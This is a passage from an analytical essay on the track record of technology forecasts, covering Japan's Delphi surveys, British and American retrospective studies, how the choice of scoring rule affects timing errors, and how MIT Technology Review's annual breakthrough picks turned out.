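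The remaining possibilities are that later topics were more ambitious or that later panels were harder to satisfy, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone. The Institute for Future Technology points out that the few topics from 1992 that came fully true were ones the experts had rated as important, whereas many of the important topics from 1971 were still unrealized.

### Waiting longer

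Yokoo observes that more topics are fully realized as the years pass, but that about 30% remain unrealized however long one waits. The 1971 survey roughly fits this pattern. Between 1989 and 2004, the share of its topics that were fully realized rose from 28% to 34%, while the unrealized share only fell from 36% to 31%. Much of the improvement seems to have come from partly realized topics becoming fully realized.

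Yokoo concludes that the remaining topics were impossible within a few decades, or had become obsolete or pointless, but this is not true of all of them. Experts have wanted a way to stop cancer from spreading through the body since at least the 1977 survey, and they have nearly always forecast it fifteen to twenty years ahead. In 1977 they forecast it for 1993. The 1982 survey listed the topic in two fields, with forecasts of 1999 and 2003. The forecasts were 2002 and 2005 in the 1987 survey, and 2007 and 2011 in the 1992 survey. In the ninth survey, in 2009, experts expected a suitable drug by 2023 and general clinical use by 2032.

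How far ahead the experts were looking makes a large difference. NISTEP compared forecast dates with outcomes in the first four surveys. Leaving aside the 1982 survey, which didn't follow the pattern, these are the approximate shares of topics that had come at least partly true:

| Expected time from survey to realization | At least partly realized |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 years | 90% |
| 11–15 years | 80% |
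| 16–20 years | 70% |
| 21–25 years | 50% |
| 25–30 years | 30% |

NISTEP takes this to show that the experts were accurate about the near future. But the table exaggerates how much accuracy falls with distance, because the panels gave credit for topics that came true late. A topic forecast in 1971 for 1980 had another 24 years to come true before the panels graded it in 2004, while one forecast for 2000 had only four. The success rate would fall with distance even if the experts dated near and distant topics equally well.

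### Which fields did best

Yokoo reports that topics in health, medicine, the life sciences, safety and the environment had high rates of realization when partly realized topics are included. Information and communications technology had the highest rate of full realization, while transport and energy did poorly. The table ranks some of the 1987 survey's fields by full realization, using the grades NISTEP's panels gave in 2004.

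| Field | Fully realized | Full or partial |
|---|---|---|
| Communications | 50% | 76% |
| Information, electronics and software | 36% | 63% |
| Agriculture, forestry and fisheries | 23% | 72% |
| Energy | 17% | 48% |
| Space | 16% | 48% |
| Transport | 10% | 48% |
| Life sciences | 8% | 75% |
| Health and medicine | 4% | 71% |
| Environment | 3% | 86% |
| Safety | 0% | 84% |
| **All fields** | **16%** | **66%** |

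The environment and safety had the largest shares of topics that came at least partly true, but the smallest shares that came fully true. No safety topic came fully true. A larger share of topics came fully true in energy than in medicine, despite energy's reputation for broken promises, though energy does far worse than medicine when partly realized topics are also counted.

One likely reason is how the topics are worded. Many medical topics are open-ended goals, such as working out how nearly all kinds of cancer begin, which was in the 1987 survey. Researchers are bound to make some progress on such a goal within twenty years but are very unlikely to finish. An energy topic more often describes a particular plant or process, which either operates or doesn't.

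The lead of communications and computing is better established, since Albright found the same lead with different judges and an American list. The rankings of other fields can change a lot between surveys. Space, for example, had a combined score of 83% for the 1982 survey and 48% for the 1987 survey, which contained only 39 space topics.

### Why topics failed

When a panel marks a topic as unrealized, it also gives a reason. Yokoo gives examples of each from the 2009 grading, with the dates by which experts had expected them:

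- **Technical difficulty:** an HIV vaccine (2003), and wide industrial use of room-temperature superconductors (2008)
- **Social problems:** disposal of high-level nuclear waste (2009), and organ transplants at close to American and European rates (2001)
- **Cost:** mining of the deep seabed (2006)
- **Replacement by another technology:** a worldwide ISDN network, which would have carried digital data over telephone lines (2004), and optical memory cards for digital books (1997)
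- **Low need:** electronic newspapers delivered by broadcast signal (2001)

Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure overall. In medicine and health, it accounted for more than three-quarters of the failures in all five surveys. Cost was about as important as technical difficulty in energy, transport and construction, and in space and marine technology. Social problems and low need mattered more in the 1971 and 1977 surveys, which had more topics about everyday life. In the 1977 survey, low need was by far the main reason for failures in home life, leisure and construction.

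Other technologies replaced unrealized topics mostly in communications. The English version of Yokoo's article gives the impression that they replaced around 30% of all unrealized topics in the 1987 and 1992 surveys, but in the Japanese original that figure applies only to communications topics.

The reasons overlap. The panel blamed low need for the failure of broadcast electronic newspapers, but many people read newspapers on screens over the internet, so "replaced" would have been at least as good a description. The topics that failed for low need also tended to be ones that the original respondents had rated as less important, so perhaps there was never much demand for them.

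How narrowly a topic describes the technology also affects whether it is judged to have been realized. In the 1971 survey, experts forecast solar cell materials that would convert more than 20% of light into electricity by 1984, and the scoring panels marked this as realized. The 1987 and 1992 surveys forecast large solar cells with the same efficiency made from amorphous silicon, which lacks a regular crystal structure, and that forecast failed. Ordinary rooftop solar panels now exceed 20%, but they use crystalline silicon. The experts correctly predicted that large, efficient solar cells would become practical, but they named the wrong material. The ninth survey's version of the topic no longer named a material.

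### Topics that came early

Experts were sometimes too pessimistic. When the panels graded each survey after about twenty years, 20% to 30% of the topics with later forecast dates had already come at least partly true. This was especially common in the life sciences, where 29 of the 46 topics that experts in the 1992 survey expected after 2010 were at least partly realized by the end of 2009. In energy and space, where experts also expected long waits, only one or two topics arrived early.

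The best-known surprise is cloning. In 1971, experts expected to be able to produce genetically identical laboratory animals from ordinary body cells by 2000. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned this way, in February 1997. Respondents to the sixth survey, who had answered just before the announcement, expected practical cloning of livestock from body cells in 2015.

Yokoo blames the Delphi method, because its median gives little weight to a few people who see a breakthrough coming. In the Japanese original, Yokoo also warns against admiring the 1971 forecast too much, since it is only a sign that about half of the experts thought cloning was possible in the long run.

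Counting partially realized topics makes early arrival look more common than it was. Yokoo lists thirteen topics from the 1992 survey that came more than five years early, all of them only partially realized. They include a direct connection between a brain and a computer, and a balance in the Earth's heat budget, achieved with the help of renewable energy and less waste heat. The planet was still warming in 2009, so the panel must have given partial credit for efforts toward that balance.

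Similarly, only three of the 64 early topics from the 1987 survey were fully realized. NISTEP lists their forecast dates as 2005, 2005 and 2006, so they were one or two years ahead of schedule when the panels graded them in 2004. There is good evidence that biology moved faster than experts expected, but very little that finished technologies arrived many years early.

### A second check, with documents

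NISTEP later commissioned a more careful review of the surveys from the 1990s and 2001. The Institute for Future Technology's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) covers 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. The researchers first looked for evidence such as press releases and news articles. They then sent NISTEP's network of experts an online questionnaire about the topics they couldn't settle from documents. Finally, people with forecasting experience reviewed the results in meetings and interviews. Unlike the earlier panels, the graders could answer "unknown".

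Kurogi and Yokoo's *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T* (2023) is NISTEP's own report on how the survey topics had turned out after twenty years. About 70% were fully or partially realized, much the same as before.

The sample was weighted slightly toward failures, which lowers the average. It contained all 1,065 topics from the seventh survey, 384 that appeared only in the sixth, and 147 from the fifth that the 2009 panels had already marked as unrealized. The rate for the other topics would be about 77% if none of the 147 had come true since, and about 67% if all of them had. Either way, the combined score for the newer surveys falls within the 64% to 84% range of the older ones.

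The review also improved on the earlier grading by counting a topic only once if it appeared in both the sixth and seventh surveys. In the separate scores for the older surveys, a goal that experts kept postponing, such as preventing the spread of cancer, counts as a new failure each time it appears.

### Can organizers grade their own survey?

NISTEP has run the surveys since 1992, chosen the panels and published the scores, and it has a reason to want high scores. Yokoo cites the 70% figure as evidence that the surveys are reliable to some extent and worth continuing. Futurists who graded their own work tended to give themselves high marks, so we should suspect that NISTEP did too.

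Biased grading is less of a worry here than with Kurzweil. The panels were mostly grading forecasts by a previous generation of experts, so few of the judges had their own reputations at stake. They also gave only 10% of the 1992 survey's topics the top grade, which is unlikely if they wanted to flatter it. The 2022 review offers some reassurance too, because it was based on a search for documents and still arrived at about 70%, though NISTEP paid for it and it used the same kind of partial credit.

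Any generosity in the grading is most likely in the partial grades, which are sometimes inconsistent. The 1971 survey forecast a traffic control system combining coordinated signals with route guidance for cities of more than a million people, which Yokoo lists as unrealized. The 1982 survey forecast wide use of a very similar system in cities of more than half a million. That seems harder to achieve, but the panel graded it partially realized.

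After twenty years, between 10% and 28% of the topics had been realized as described, and between 64% and 84% had been realized at least in part. I would treat the first figures as a lower limit on the share of technologies that arrived, and the second as an upper limit. A reasonable judge would probably put the share well inside those limits, but the published grades don't show where.

### A topic is not a promise to change the world

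The topics also differ from the technologies that magazines and futurists herald. Some would have been momentous, like room-temperature superconductors, while others were quite modest, but each counts as one topic. The 1992 survey included an instrument for detecting substances at parts per trillion, and the 1987 survey included spending about 1% of the construction cost of public buildings on making them look better.

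The choice of topics also favors success. For the eighth survey, the panels generally chose topics they thought achievable by 2035, the end of the survey's horizon. Yokoo points out that the surveys also include deliberately challenging topics, and sometimes rival technologies that could not all succeed. Still, experts had already excluded most of what they considered hopeless, whereas technologies on magazine covers don't go through that screening.

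In the first four surveys, NISTEP found that topics rated more important generally had higher rates of full or partial realization. It attributes this to people having worked on them properly. Governments and companies can fund whatever experts call important, so some of the forecasts may have helped bring about the technologies they predicted. That makes them less impressive as predictions, but the technologies did arrive.

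However, "important" meant important to Japan in the respondents' opinion, and the grades don't measure how a technology affected society once it existed. Even a topic about wide diffusion can pass without any larger change in society. The eighth survey at least separated two of the stages by asking when the technology would work and when people would be able to use it in products or services.

The surveys can also describe a technology's uses correctly without showing companies which product will matter most. Yokoo shows that every survey from 1971 to 1992 described services that people now get through the internet, such as booking travel, ordering goods, exchanging second-hand items and watching films from a digital library, though none used the word "internet". Yet *Predictive value of horizon scanning for future scenarios* describes how many Japanese companies had to give up their mobile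 phone and smartphone businesses while the market was still young. Observers blamed the lack of a national vision of how phones would become the core of the electronics industry.

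## On time, late or never: what dated forecasts show

Japan's panels gave a topic the same grade whether it came true on the expected date or fifteen years later. Their scores therefore help show whether forecast technologies arrive, but not whether they arrive on time. A forecaster who dates everything ten years too early may still be excellent at predicting which technologies will arrive, though anyone who invested based on those dates would probably lose money.

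Checking when a forecast event happened takes more work than checking whether it happened. The scorer needs forecasts that name a year and has to find the year each event occurred. The timing error is the gap between the two dates. If experts forecast a technology for 1990 and it arrived in 1987, it was three years early.

### Missed dates in Britain

In the mid-1990s the British government asked fifteen sector panels of experts to consider trends across the economy over the next ten to twenty years, according to *Science Shaping the Future?* (1997), a summary from Parliament's science and technology office (POST). The program included a Delphi survey, and in *The UK technology foresight programme* (2009), Brandes compared its forecast dates with what had happened. The experts had expected about two-thirds of the survey's statements to come true by 2004, but only a fraction had by 2006.

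Rushed work may partly explain the panels' forecasting errors. The Royal Society complained that tight timetables and too little secretarial help had pushed the panels to reach conclusions before they had fully analyzed the data. Haste alone should make some forecasts too early and others too late, but the Society also thought the panels had done too little work on alternative scenarios. People who consider only the scenario where everything goes to plan tend to expect things too soon.

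Brandes's check was also early, so a statement due in 2004 that came true in 2010 counts against the British experts. Britain didn't run a series of surveys that would make later checks routine. The second British round (1999–2002) had no Delphi survey, according to *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003) from ITAS, a German institute for technology assessment.

HSE University's *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation* describes a recent study of 167 Japanese transport topics, in which only about 25% of 647 observations were accurate. Accuracy fell from 26.4% in the first round of answers to 23.4% in the second. The researchers suspect that feedback between rounds encouraged conformity. They may be right, but chance could easily produce a three-point gap in a sample of this size.

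They also found that forecasts were least accurate for technologies in the middle of their development, when people were first putting them to practical use or making early improvements. Forecasts about technologies still in research, or already spreading, were much more accurate. Alexey Sukharev, one of the researchers, suggests that experts struggle to tell which of several workable designs will win commercially, as with battery and hydrogen cars.

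### How close counts as on time?

Few technologies arrive in exactly the predicted year, so anyone scoring forecasts has to decide how large an error to allow. Carie Mullins and colleagues at the Tauri Group, an American consulting firm, used a 30% rule in a series of studies that began with work for the US Defense Department. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

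Mullins completed a tally of technology forecasts for the department in 2012, according to New Space Economy, a site that covers the space business. The team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 of them specific enough to assess, and then established the outcomes of 1,055. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a theoretical random guess, and forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion.

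About half of the assessable forecasts therefore have no score. This could make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because researchers can find product launches and news stories about a technology that arrived but may find very little about one that never did.

An earlier round of the project, with about 300 forecasts, led to the journal article *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). It tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives the success rates as 38% to 39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones. Fye and colleagues had removed forecasts more than twenty years ahead as outliers.

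Fye and colleagues also assessed whether predicted events happened separately from when they happened. Events predicted by experts were more likely to have happened than those predicted by quantitative methods, but the quantitative forecasts came closer to the right date. This may be because experts know what researchers are attempting and which attempts look feasible. Someone with twenty years of cost data can extend the trend to estimate when a product will become affordable, but can't tell from it whether anyone wants the product.

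Their forecasts were as likely to date an event too late as too early. That is hard to reconcile with the record of the British experts, who expected far too much too soon.

### Long-range forecasts, checked in 2018

In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) applied the 30% rule to forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned the study and chose the source documents. Mullins's team used 16 of them, including *The Year 2000*, RAND's 1964 Delphi survey, two NASA studies and several United Nations reports. The 16 documents yielded 761 assessable forecasts, and the team could establish what had happened for 435 of them.

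Only 128 of the 435 forecasts were about technology. The rest concerned population, the economy, energy, natural resources and the environment. Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time, close to the 35% for the whole set. Economic forecasts did worst, at about 18%.

The table separates events that had happened at all from those that happened on time. Its counts of events that had happened include twelve extreme errors that Mullins left out.

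| Method | Forecasts checked | Had happened by 2018 | Happened on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical trends | 80 | 68% | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 70% | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 59% | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 52% | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 36% | 16% |
| Other or several methods | 15 | 87% | 53% |
| **All** | **435** | **57%** | **35%** |

About a third of the forecasts came true roughly when predicted, another fifth came true well before or after, and 43% had not come true. Half of the 16 documents have the year 2000 in their titles, which means many of the unfulfilled forecasts were nearly two decades overdue. Some forecasts, however, could not come true late. A forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.5% a year from 1990 to 2000 was either right or wrong when the decade ended.

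Experts came last in both columns, but comparing them with the numerical forecasts mostly shows that city growth is easier to predict than scientific breakthroughs. All but one of the 61 expert forecasts come from RAND's 1964 survey, whose panel considered such things as the control of gravity. The numerical forecasts include United Nations projections of urban and rural population. The ranking is therefore weak evidence against the finding that experts are good at predicting whether something will happen. A fair test would use both methods on the same questions.

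The RAND figures are still valuable because they include the misses, which RAND's own selection of successes left out. By 2018, 22 of the 61 expert forecasts had come true, 10 of them on time. About a quarter of the forecasts were for more than 35 years ahead, and none of those succeeded.

#### Does distance matter?

Success rates in the 2018 study hardly changed with how far ahead the forecasts were made. They were 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years, and 36% beyond 20 years. Mullins concludes that forecasts for one time frame were no more accurate than those for another.

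The 30% rule lets a ten-year forecast miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine, so distant forecasts pass more easily. Mullins calculated that a random guess would pass about 12% of the time at ten years and 32% at thirty. The ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as chance, while the longest ones may have done little better than guessing. An equal success rate at every distance means that errors, measured in years, grew with the length of the forecast.

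The long-range rates are also far above the 14% that Fye and colleagues found. The choice of documents probably explains much of the difference. Open Philanthropy selected them partly for analytical rigor, and 19 of the 28 forecasts from one NASA study succeeded.

#### Problems with the method

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, explains why Open Philanthropy learned less from the study than it had hoped. He finds the random-guess benchmark unconvincing. A good reason to doubt it is that the calculation assumes every event happens within a 59-year period, but 43% of these events had not happened.

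Mullins also states that all the methods beat an uninformed guess, but the experts scored below the 21% benchmark for guessing. The statistical test could only detect whether a method was worse than guessing, so its failure to show that the experts were worse is not evidence that they were better.

Vague wording makes arrival dates uncertain too. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast of a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Its arrival date could fall in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users.

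Open Philanthropy also criticizes Mullins for treating every forecast as a prediction of when something will first happen. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual level that year was about 370, so the forecast overstated the rise by roughly a quarter. But the level reached 380 around 2005, and a five-year delay is well within 30% of the forecast's 28-year horizon, so the forecast would count as a success. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the study. The percentages are rough, but the gap between 57% and 35% is wide enough to show that judging forecasts on when an event happens is a much harder test than judging them on whether it happens at all.

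### Ready by the deadline

The forecasts that Kott and Perconti assessed scored much higher, but under a different rule. They took 81 statements about ground-warfare technology in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists rated the statements in their own fields, giving 637 ratings in all. A statement counted as entirely true if someone, somewhere in the world, had built and tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally. Raters could also give partial credit.

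The average score was 0.76 out of 1, and 66 of the 81 statements (81%) scored at least a half. Statements about sensing, computing and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about physical things such as vehicles, armor and guns. Albright and the Japanese panels found the same advantage for information technology.

Kott and Perconti contrast their 0.76 with the 14% from Fye and colleagues, but the scoring rules are too different for a fair comparison. With a deadline, early arrivals count as successes, however early. Suppose someone in 1995 predicted a system for 2020 and armies were already testing it in 2005. The forecast meets Kott and Perconti's deadline but fails under the 30% rule, which required the system to arrive between about 2012 and 2027.

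The list also included contradictory forecasts, which helped the score. One was that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms, and another was that an aircraft would carry a laser able to destroy other aircraft, so at least one was almost bound to be right. The same was true of two statements about electromagnetic guns. Two of Kott and Perconti's choices tended to lower the score. They removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research goes well" became "will be available", and they published two years before the deadline, so they could not count technologies that arrived in the final two years.

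Kott was the chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory and Perconti was its director, and they argue that such forecasts can guide research spending, so they had some reason to welcome a good result. Their most generous measure, which gives 89%, counts any statement that pointed to a field where research had advanced and was still active. Japan's forecasts of a way to stop cancer from spreading would pass that test in every survey, even though no such treatment has arrived.

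The 0.76 is best read as the share of these technologies that someone had built by the deadline. Kott and Perconti ignored adoption because armies often don't buy a new weapon until they need it.

In a small study from 1981, forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved right, though tossing a coin for each would do at least as well about one time in twenty.

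### What the experts failed to expect

A success rate covers only the technologies that forecasters named. *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight* (Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues, 2019) compared a foresight exercise on medical devices with the technology that existed five years later. It found technologies that experts had expected but that had not arrived (false positives), and others that had arrived although the experts had not expected them (false negatives).

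Apreda and colleagues blame cognitive and motivational biases for forecasting errors. They think experts struggle to keep focusing on the function a device has to perform. Japan's forecasts of efficient solar cells seem to fit this explanation, because they named the wrong material. However, some of the false positives in medical devices may only have been late, because five years is a short wait.

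False negatives matter a great deal to an army or a company that a new technology takes by surprise. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they didn't count them.

### Why the errors seem to balance

The British experts and the forecasters in the American studies may have been equally optimistic. Brandes's comparison includes statements that had not come true, but Fye and colleagues could calculate a timing error only for events that had happened. Their calculation therefore leaves out overdue forecasts, all of which had dates that were too early, and this makes forecasters look less optimistic than they were.

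The RAND panel shows how large the effect can be. Of its 61 expert forecasts in the 2018 study, 39 had not come true. Leaving aside three extreme errors, the other 19 came true an average of 6.3 years before the predicted date, which, taken alone, suggests that the experts were too cautious. If we rank all 61 from earliest to latest, with the unfulfilled ones last, the middle forecast is one that still hasn't come true.

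Even the 6.3 years is doubtful. The panel forecast that the military would be using a lightweight, rocket-type weapon for individual soldiers by 1984. The scorers matched this to the bazooka, which dates from 1942, and recorded it as 42 years early. The panel presumably meant something else, and Mullins suspected this too. Mullins removed this and eleven other extreme errors before averaging. Nine of the twelve were "early", and in five cases the event had happened before the forecast. Milder misreadings of this kind probably remain in the averages.

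Across all methods, the 236 events that Mullins could date, excluding outliers, happened on average about one year earlier than forecast. Mullins concludes that long-term forecasts are equally likely to be too early or too late. This fairly describes those 236 forecasts, but it leaves out another 187 for which there was no timing error to measure.

The same problem affects TechCast, a project that forecasts when technologies will reach 30% adoption in industrialized countries. Kott and Perconti report that its average errors were +3 and −1 years for forecasts ten years ahead. Those errors are impressively small, but the averages can't include technologies that never reach 30% adoption.

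Missing forecasts probably explain much of the difference between the British and American results, but the British panels may also have been unusually hopeful.

### One hundred forecasts, scored three times

Suppose that a panel names one hundred technologies and expects every one of them to arrive in ten years. This is what happens:

| Arrives in | Technologies | Timing error |
|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 20 | 5 years early |
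| Year 10 | 15 | None |
| Year 15 | 12 | 5 years late |
| Year 20 | 4 | 10 years late |
| Year 25 | 5 | 15 years late |
| Year 30 | 4 | 20 years late |
| Not by year 30 | 40 | Unknown |

Three scorers look at the list at different times, and each averages the timing errors of the technologies that have arrived so far.

| Scoring date | Arrived | Missing | Average timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 35 | 65 | 2.9 years early |
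| Year 20 | 51 | 49 | None |
| Year 30 | 60 | 40 | 2.6 years late |

Someone who scores the panel's forecasts at year 10 will inevitably find them too pessimistic, because nothing has had time to arrive late. By year 20, early and late arrivals cancel out exactly, so the same forecasts seem unbiased. Someone who scores them at year 30 finds them too optimistic.

A median that includes the technologies that have not arrived is more reliable. Half of the hundred have arrived by year 20, so the median forecast is ten years late. The scorer can calculate this in year 20, and later arrivals will not change it. Before half have arrived, the scorer knows only that the median delay is at least as long as the wait so far.

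The list also shows how much the scoring rule matters. In year 30, the panel scores 15% if technologies had to arrive within 30% of the predicted time, 35% if they had to arrive by the deadline, and 60% if they only had to arrive. Partial credit aside, Mullins, Kott and Perconti, and the Japanese panels used these three rules, respectively. Much of the spread in published success rates could come from the choice of rule, even if the forecasters were equally good.

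### Separating "late" from "never"

After thirty years, 25 of the hundred technologies have arrived late and 40 have not arrived. The final number of late arrivals must be between 25 and 65, and the number that never arrive between zero and 40. To narrow these ranges, we can look at how quickly overdue technologies have been arriving.

By the deadline, 65 of the forecast technologies had not arrived. Over the next ten years, 16 of them (25%) did, and 9 of the remaining 49 (18%) arrived in the following decade. The arrival rate therefore fell by about a quarter. If it keeps falling by a quarter every decade, roughly 17 of the remaining 40 will eventually arrive and 23 never will.

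That estimate depends heavily on the assumed arrival rate. If the rate stays at 18% per decade, every technology eventually arrives, although 14 or 15 would take more than eighty years from the forecast. If no more arrive, all 40 count as "never". Thirty years of data aren't enough to rule out either possibility, so a scorer should give the range along with the best guess.

Real collections of forecasts are harder to analyze because some forecasts have been overdue for much longer than others. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they commonly handle it with the Kaplan–Meier method. This method includes each case for as long as it was observed, without assuming that the case ended when observation did.

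Say the panel made another fifty ten-year forecasts, which are now only ten years overdue. At their deadline 30 were missing, and 6 of those have since arrived. The calculation goes like this:

1. At the deadline, 95 of the 150 forecasts in both lists were missing, or 63%.
2. In the first ten years overdue, 22 of those 95 arrived, so 77% of them stayed missing.
3. In the second ten years overdue, only the older list has any data. There, 9 of 49 arrived, so 82% stayed missing.
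4. Multiplying 63%, 77% and 82% gives about 40% still missing twenty years after the deadline.

Counting every forecast unfulfilled so far would give 64 out of 150, or 43%, which is too high because the newer forecasts have had less time to come true. The overestimate would be larger if more of the forecasts were recent. The method assumes that the newer forecasts are as likely to come true as the older ones, which may be wrong. In Japan, for instance, the later surveys may have contained more ambitious topics.

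This count should exclude forecasts that aren't yet due, even those that have already come true, because counting only the early successes would repeat the bias in NISTEP's 2005 review.

Marking a technology "never" requires no extrapolation if something else has replaced it, as happened with a worldwide ISDN network. Doing so because people have lost interest is riskier, since people lost interest in video calling before it became common.

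Many scorers don't revise a grade once they have given it. State of AI Report's *Predictions*, a review of the publication's own yearly forecasts, describes a 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single AI model. The publication graded it a miss a year later, but it came true after that. The review defends enforcing the deadline because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast." That is right for judging the publication's timing, but anyone counting how many predicted developments eventually happened should move this one from "wrong" to "late".

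The real lists give only an upper limit on the share of forecast developments that never arrive, since any that haven't arrived yet still could. That limit is 43% for all the forecasts in Mullins's 2018 study, 64% for the RAND experts' forecasts, and around 30% for Japan's surveys. The Japanese figure counts partial successes as arrivals, and it barely falls as more time passes.

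## Annual breakthrough lists and what became of their picks

Most of the forecasts scored so far said that something would exist by a certain year. Several organizations make bolder forecasts in annual lists of technologies that they expect to change how people live or work. The best known list comes from the magazine MIT Technology Review. Its editors published their first ten picks in January 2001, skipped 2002, and have named ten a year since, for a total of 250 by January 2026.

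### What the editors promise

Technology Review's first list was titled "Ten emerging technologies that will change the world". The editors consulted leading experts and called their picks "educated predictions" in the introduction. For each pick, they profiled one innovator who represented the field. They expected the technologies to profoundly affect the economy and daily life, and invited readers to keep the issue and see how well the predictions held up.

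They were less clear about when to judge the picks. The introduction said the ten areas deserved attention "in the decade to come", but *Plastic chips, brain machines* (Fried, 2000) quotes David Rotman, then the deputy editor, as wanting things that "over the next five years would begin to have a major impact". A reader could therefore fairly have judged them in either 2006 or 2011.

The promises soon became softer. In 2005 the editors wrote that any of their picks "could change your world", and in 2006 that the picks were "worth keeping an eye on", though they still expected a significant impact soon. The 2006 phrase would be hard to prove wrong. The tone was firmer again by 2021, when MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2021) promised advances with staying power that would change how we live and work.

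The selection criteria are loose. Duarte and Zhang (2025), in *techno-optimism and the flop*, find that the only consistent criterion is whether a technology has the potential to change our lives. They also describe an essay Bill Gates wrote about the breakthroughs in 2019. Gates took the plow as the model of a breakthrough and asked whether an invention improves the quality of life or its length.

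### Four large markets from forty picks

Jeffrey Funk, a former professor who writes about the economics of new technologies, checked the 40 picks from the lists of 2001 and 2003 to 2005. About a decade later, four of them (10%) had markets of more than $10 billion. With so few picks, the long-run share reaching that size for lists like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 24%.

Market size is a useful test because it puts a DNA analyzer and a piece of software on the same scale and doesn't require anyone to judge whether a vague promise came true. The $10 billion threshold isn't very high, since it was about 0.013% of the world economy in 2015.

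However, it measures spending, which can differ greatly from use or benefit. Suppose a laboratory cuts the price of a medical test by 90% and four times as many patients take it. Spending on the test falls by 60%, so the market for a technology can shrink while its use grows. Free software may barely count in this measure.

The boundaries of a market are also unclear. The fingerprint sensor in a phone costs very little, so the biometrics market looks small if we count only sensors but enormous if we include the phones that rely on them. The data mining market could mean sales of specialized software or most of the online advertising business.

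Whether electronic books succeeded depends on the measure. Funk counts them among the large markets that the magazine missed. But IFMA's *The Most Hyped Technology of Every Year From 2000-2018* (2019), a review from an association of facility managers, lists e-readers among the technologies that underwhelmed, because only 19% of American adults owned one. Both can be right, since people buy electronic books to read on phones and tablets, and a fifth of adults can support a large market.

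So the test is better at identifying failures than successes. If a technology has sold very little after ten years, it probably hasn't changed the economy much, unless it is free or very cheap. A technology that passes may only have replaced an older product of the same kind, so identifying transformation requires a stricter threshold.

### What the magazine left out

Funk also found that the editors had never picked smartphones or cloud computing, two of the most important technologies of the period.

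MIT Technology Review's *Other People's Breakthrough Technologies* compares the magazine's picks with a list of twelve from the consulting firm McKinsey, which included the mobile internet and the cloud. The magazine says it chooses specific technologies and leaves out broad trends like these.

This defense is reasonable for the cloud but not for the smartphone, which is a very specific product. The editors have also broken the rule. Their first list included data mining and biometrics, and they described all ten picks as "areas of technology". The 2021 list included "remote everything".

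The lists later included some refinements of technologies they had omitted, such as new tools for cloud programming in 2010 and extra-private smartphones in 2014, but only after the cloud and the smartphone had succeeded.

A list of only ten things a year will miss a lot, so a few omissions prove little. To find out how many large markets the editors foresaw, we would need a separate list of those markets, and compiling one requires deciding what counts as a single technology.

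### The 2001 list, twenty-five years on

The first list is now old enough to score by use instead of sales. In the table below, a pick counts as widely used if a large share of the intended people or firms use it in roughly the form the editors described. The grades are judgments, and some could easily go the other way.

| Pick | Hope in 2001 | Position in 2026 | Widely used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data mining | Finding patterns in huge databases | Routine in business and science | Yes |
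| Biometrics | Recognizing faces as well as fingerprints | The usual way to unlock a phone | Yes |
| Digital rights management | Copy protection that lawful users barely notice | Standard for streamed films | Yes |
| Natural-language processing | Extended conversations with computers | Chatbots discuss almost anything | Yes |
| Microfluidics | Faster, cheaper tests on tiny drops of liquid | Common in biology laboratories | Yes |
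| Flexible transistors | Plastic chips as a possible replacement for silicon | Folding screens bend, but their transistors are mostly not plastic | Not as described |
| Microphotonics | Crystals that steer light through internet switches | Data centers use optical chips, mostly without such crystals | Not as described |
| Untangling code | A new way to organize large programs | Built into some programming tools, rare as a general style | No |
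| Brain-machine interfaces | Artificial limbs under the brain's direct control | Mostly in trials with paralyzed patients | No |
| Robot design | Robots that build robots, and cheap household helpers | Robot vacuum cleaners, but few other helpers | No |

Five of the ten picks are in wide use, or seven if we count flexible transistors and microphotonics, though related technologies did much of what those two were expected to do. Japan's forecasts of efficient solar cells are similarly hard to score because they named the wrong material.

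The 50% success rate is much higher than Funk's 10%, partly because the test is easier and partly because the technologies had longer to spread. But two of the five successes, data mining and biometrics, were hardly predictions, because Fried notes that they were already in fairly wide use when the list came out. Of the other eight picks, three succeeded, or 38%.

An early version of "untangling code" was also already available, as a free test version for the Java language. The method, called aspect-oriented programming, lets a programmer write a piece of code once and have it inserted automatically throughout a program. It worked, but most programmers never adopted it as their usual way of writing software.

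Rotman returned to the list in 2021. *AI Talk* (2021), a 3M Health Information Systems column summarizing the magazine's look back, names data mining and natural-language processing as the fields that had thrived, and brain-machine interfaces and flexible transistors as the busts. It describes brain-machine interfaces as "pretty much in the same state today as in 2001".

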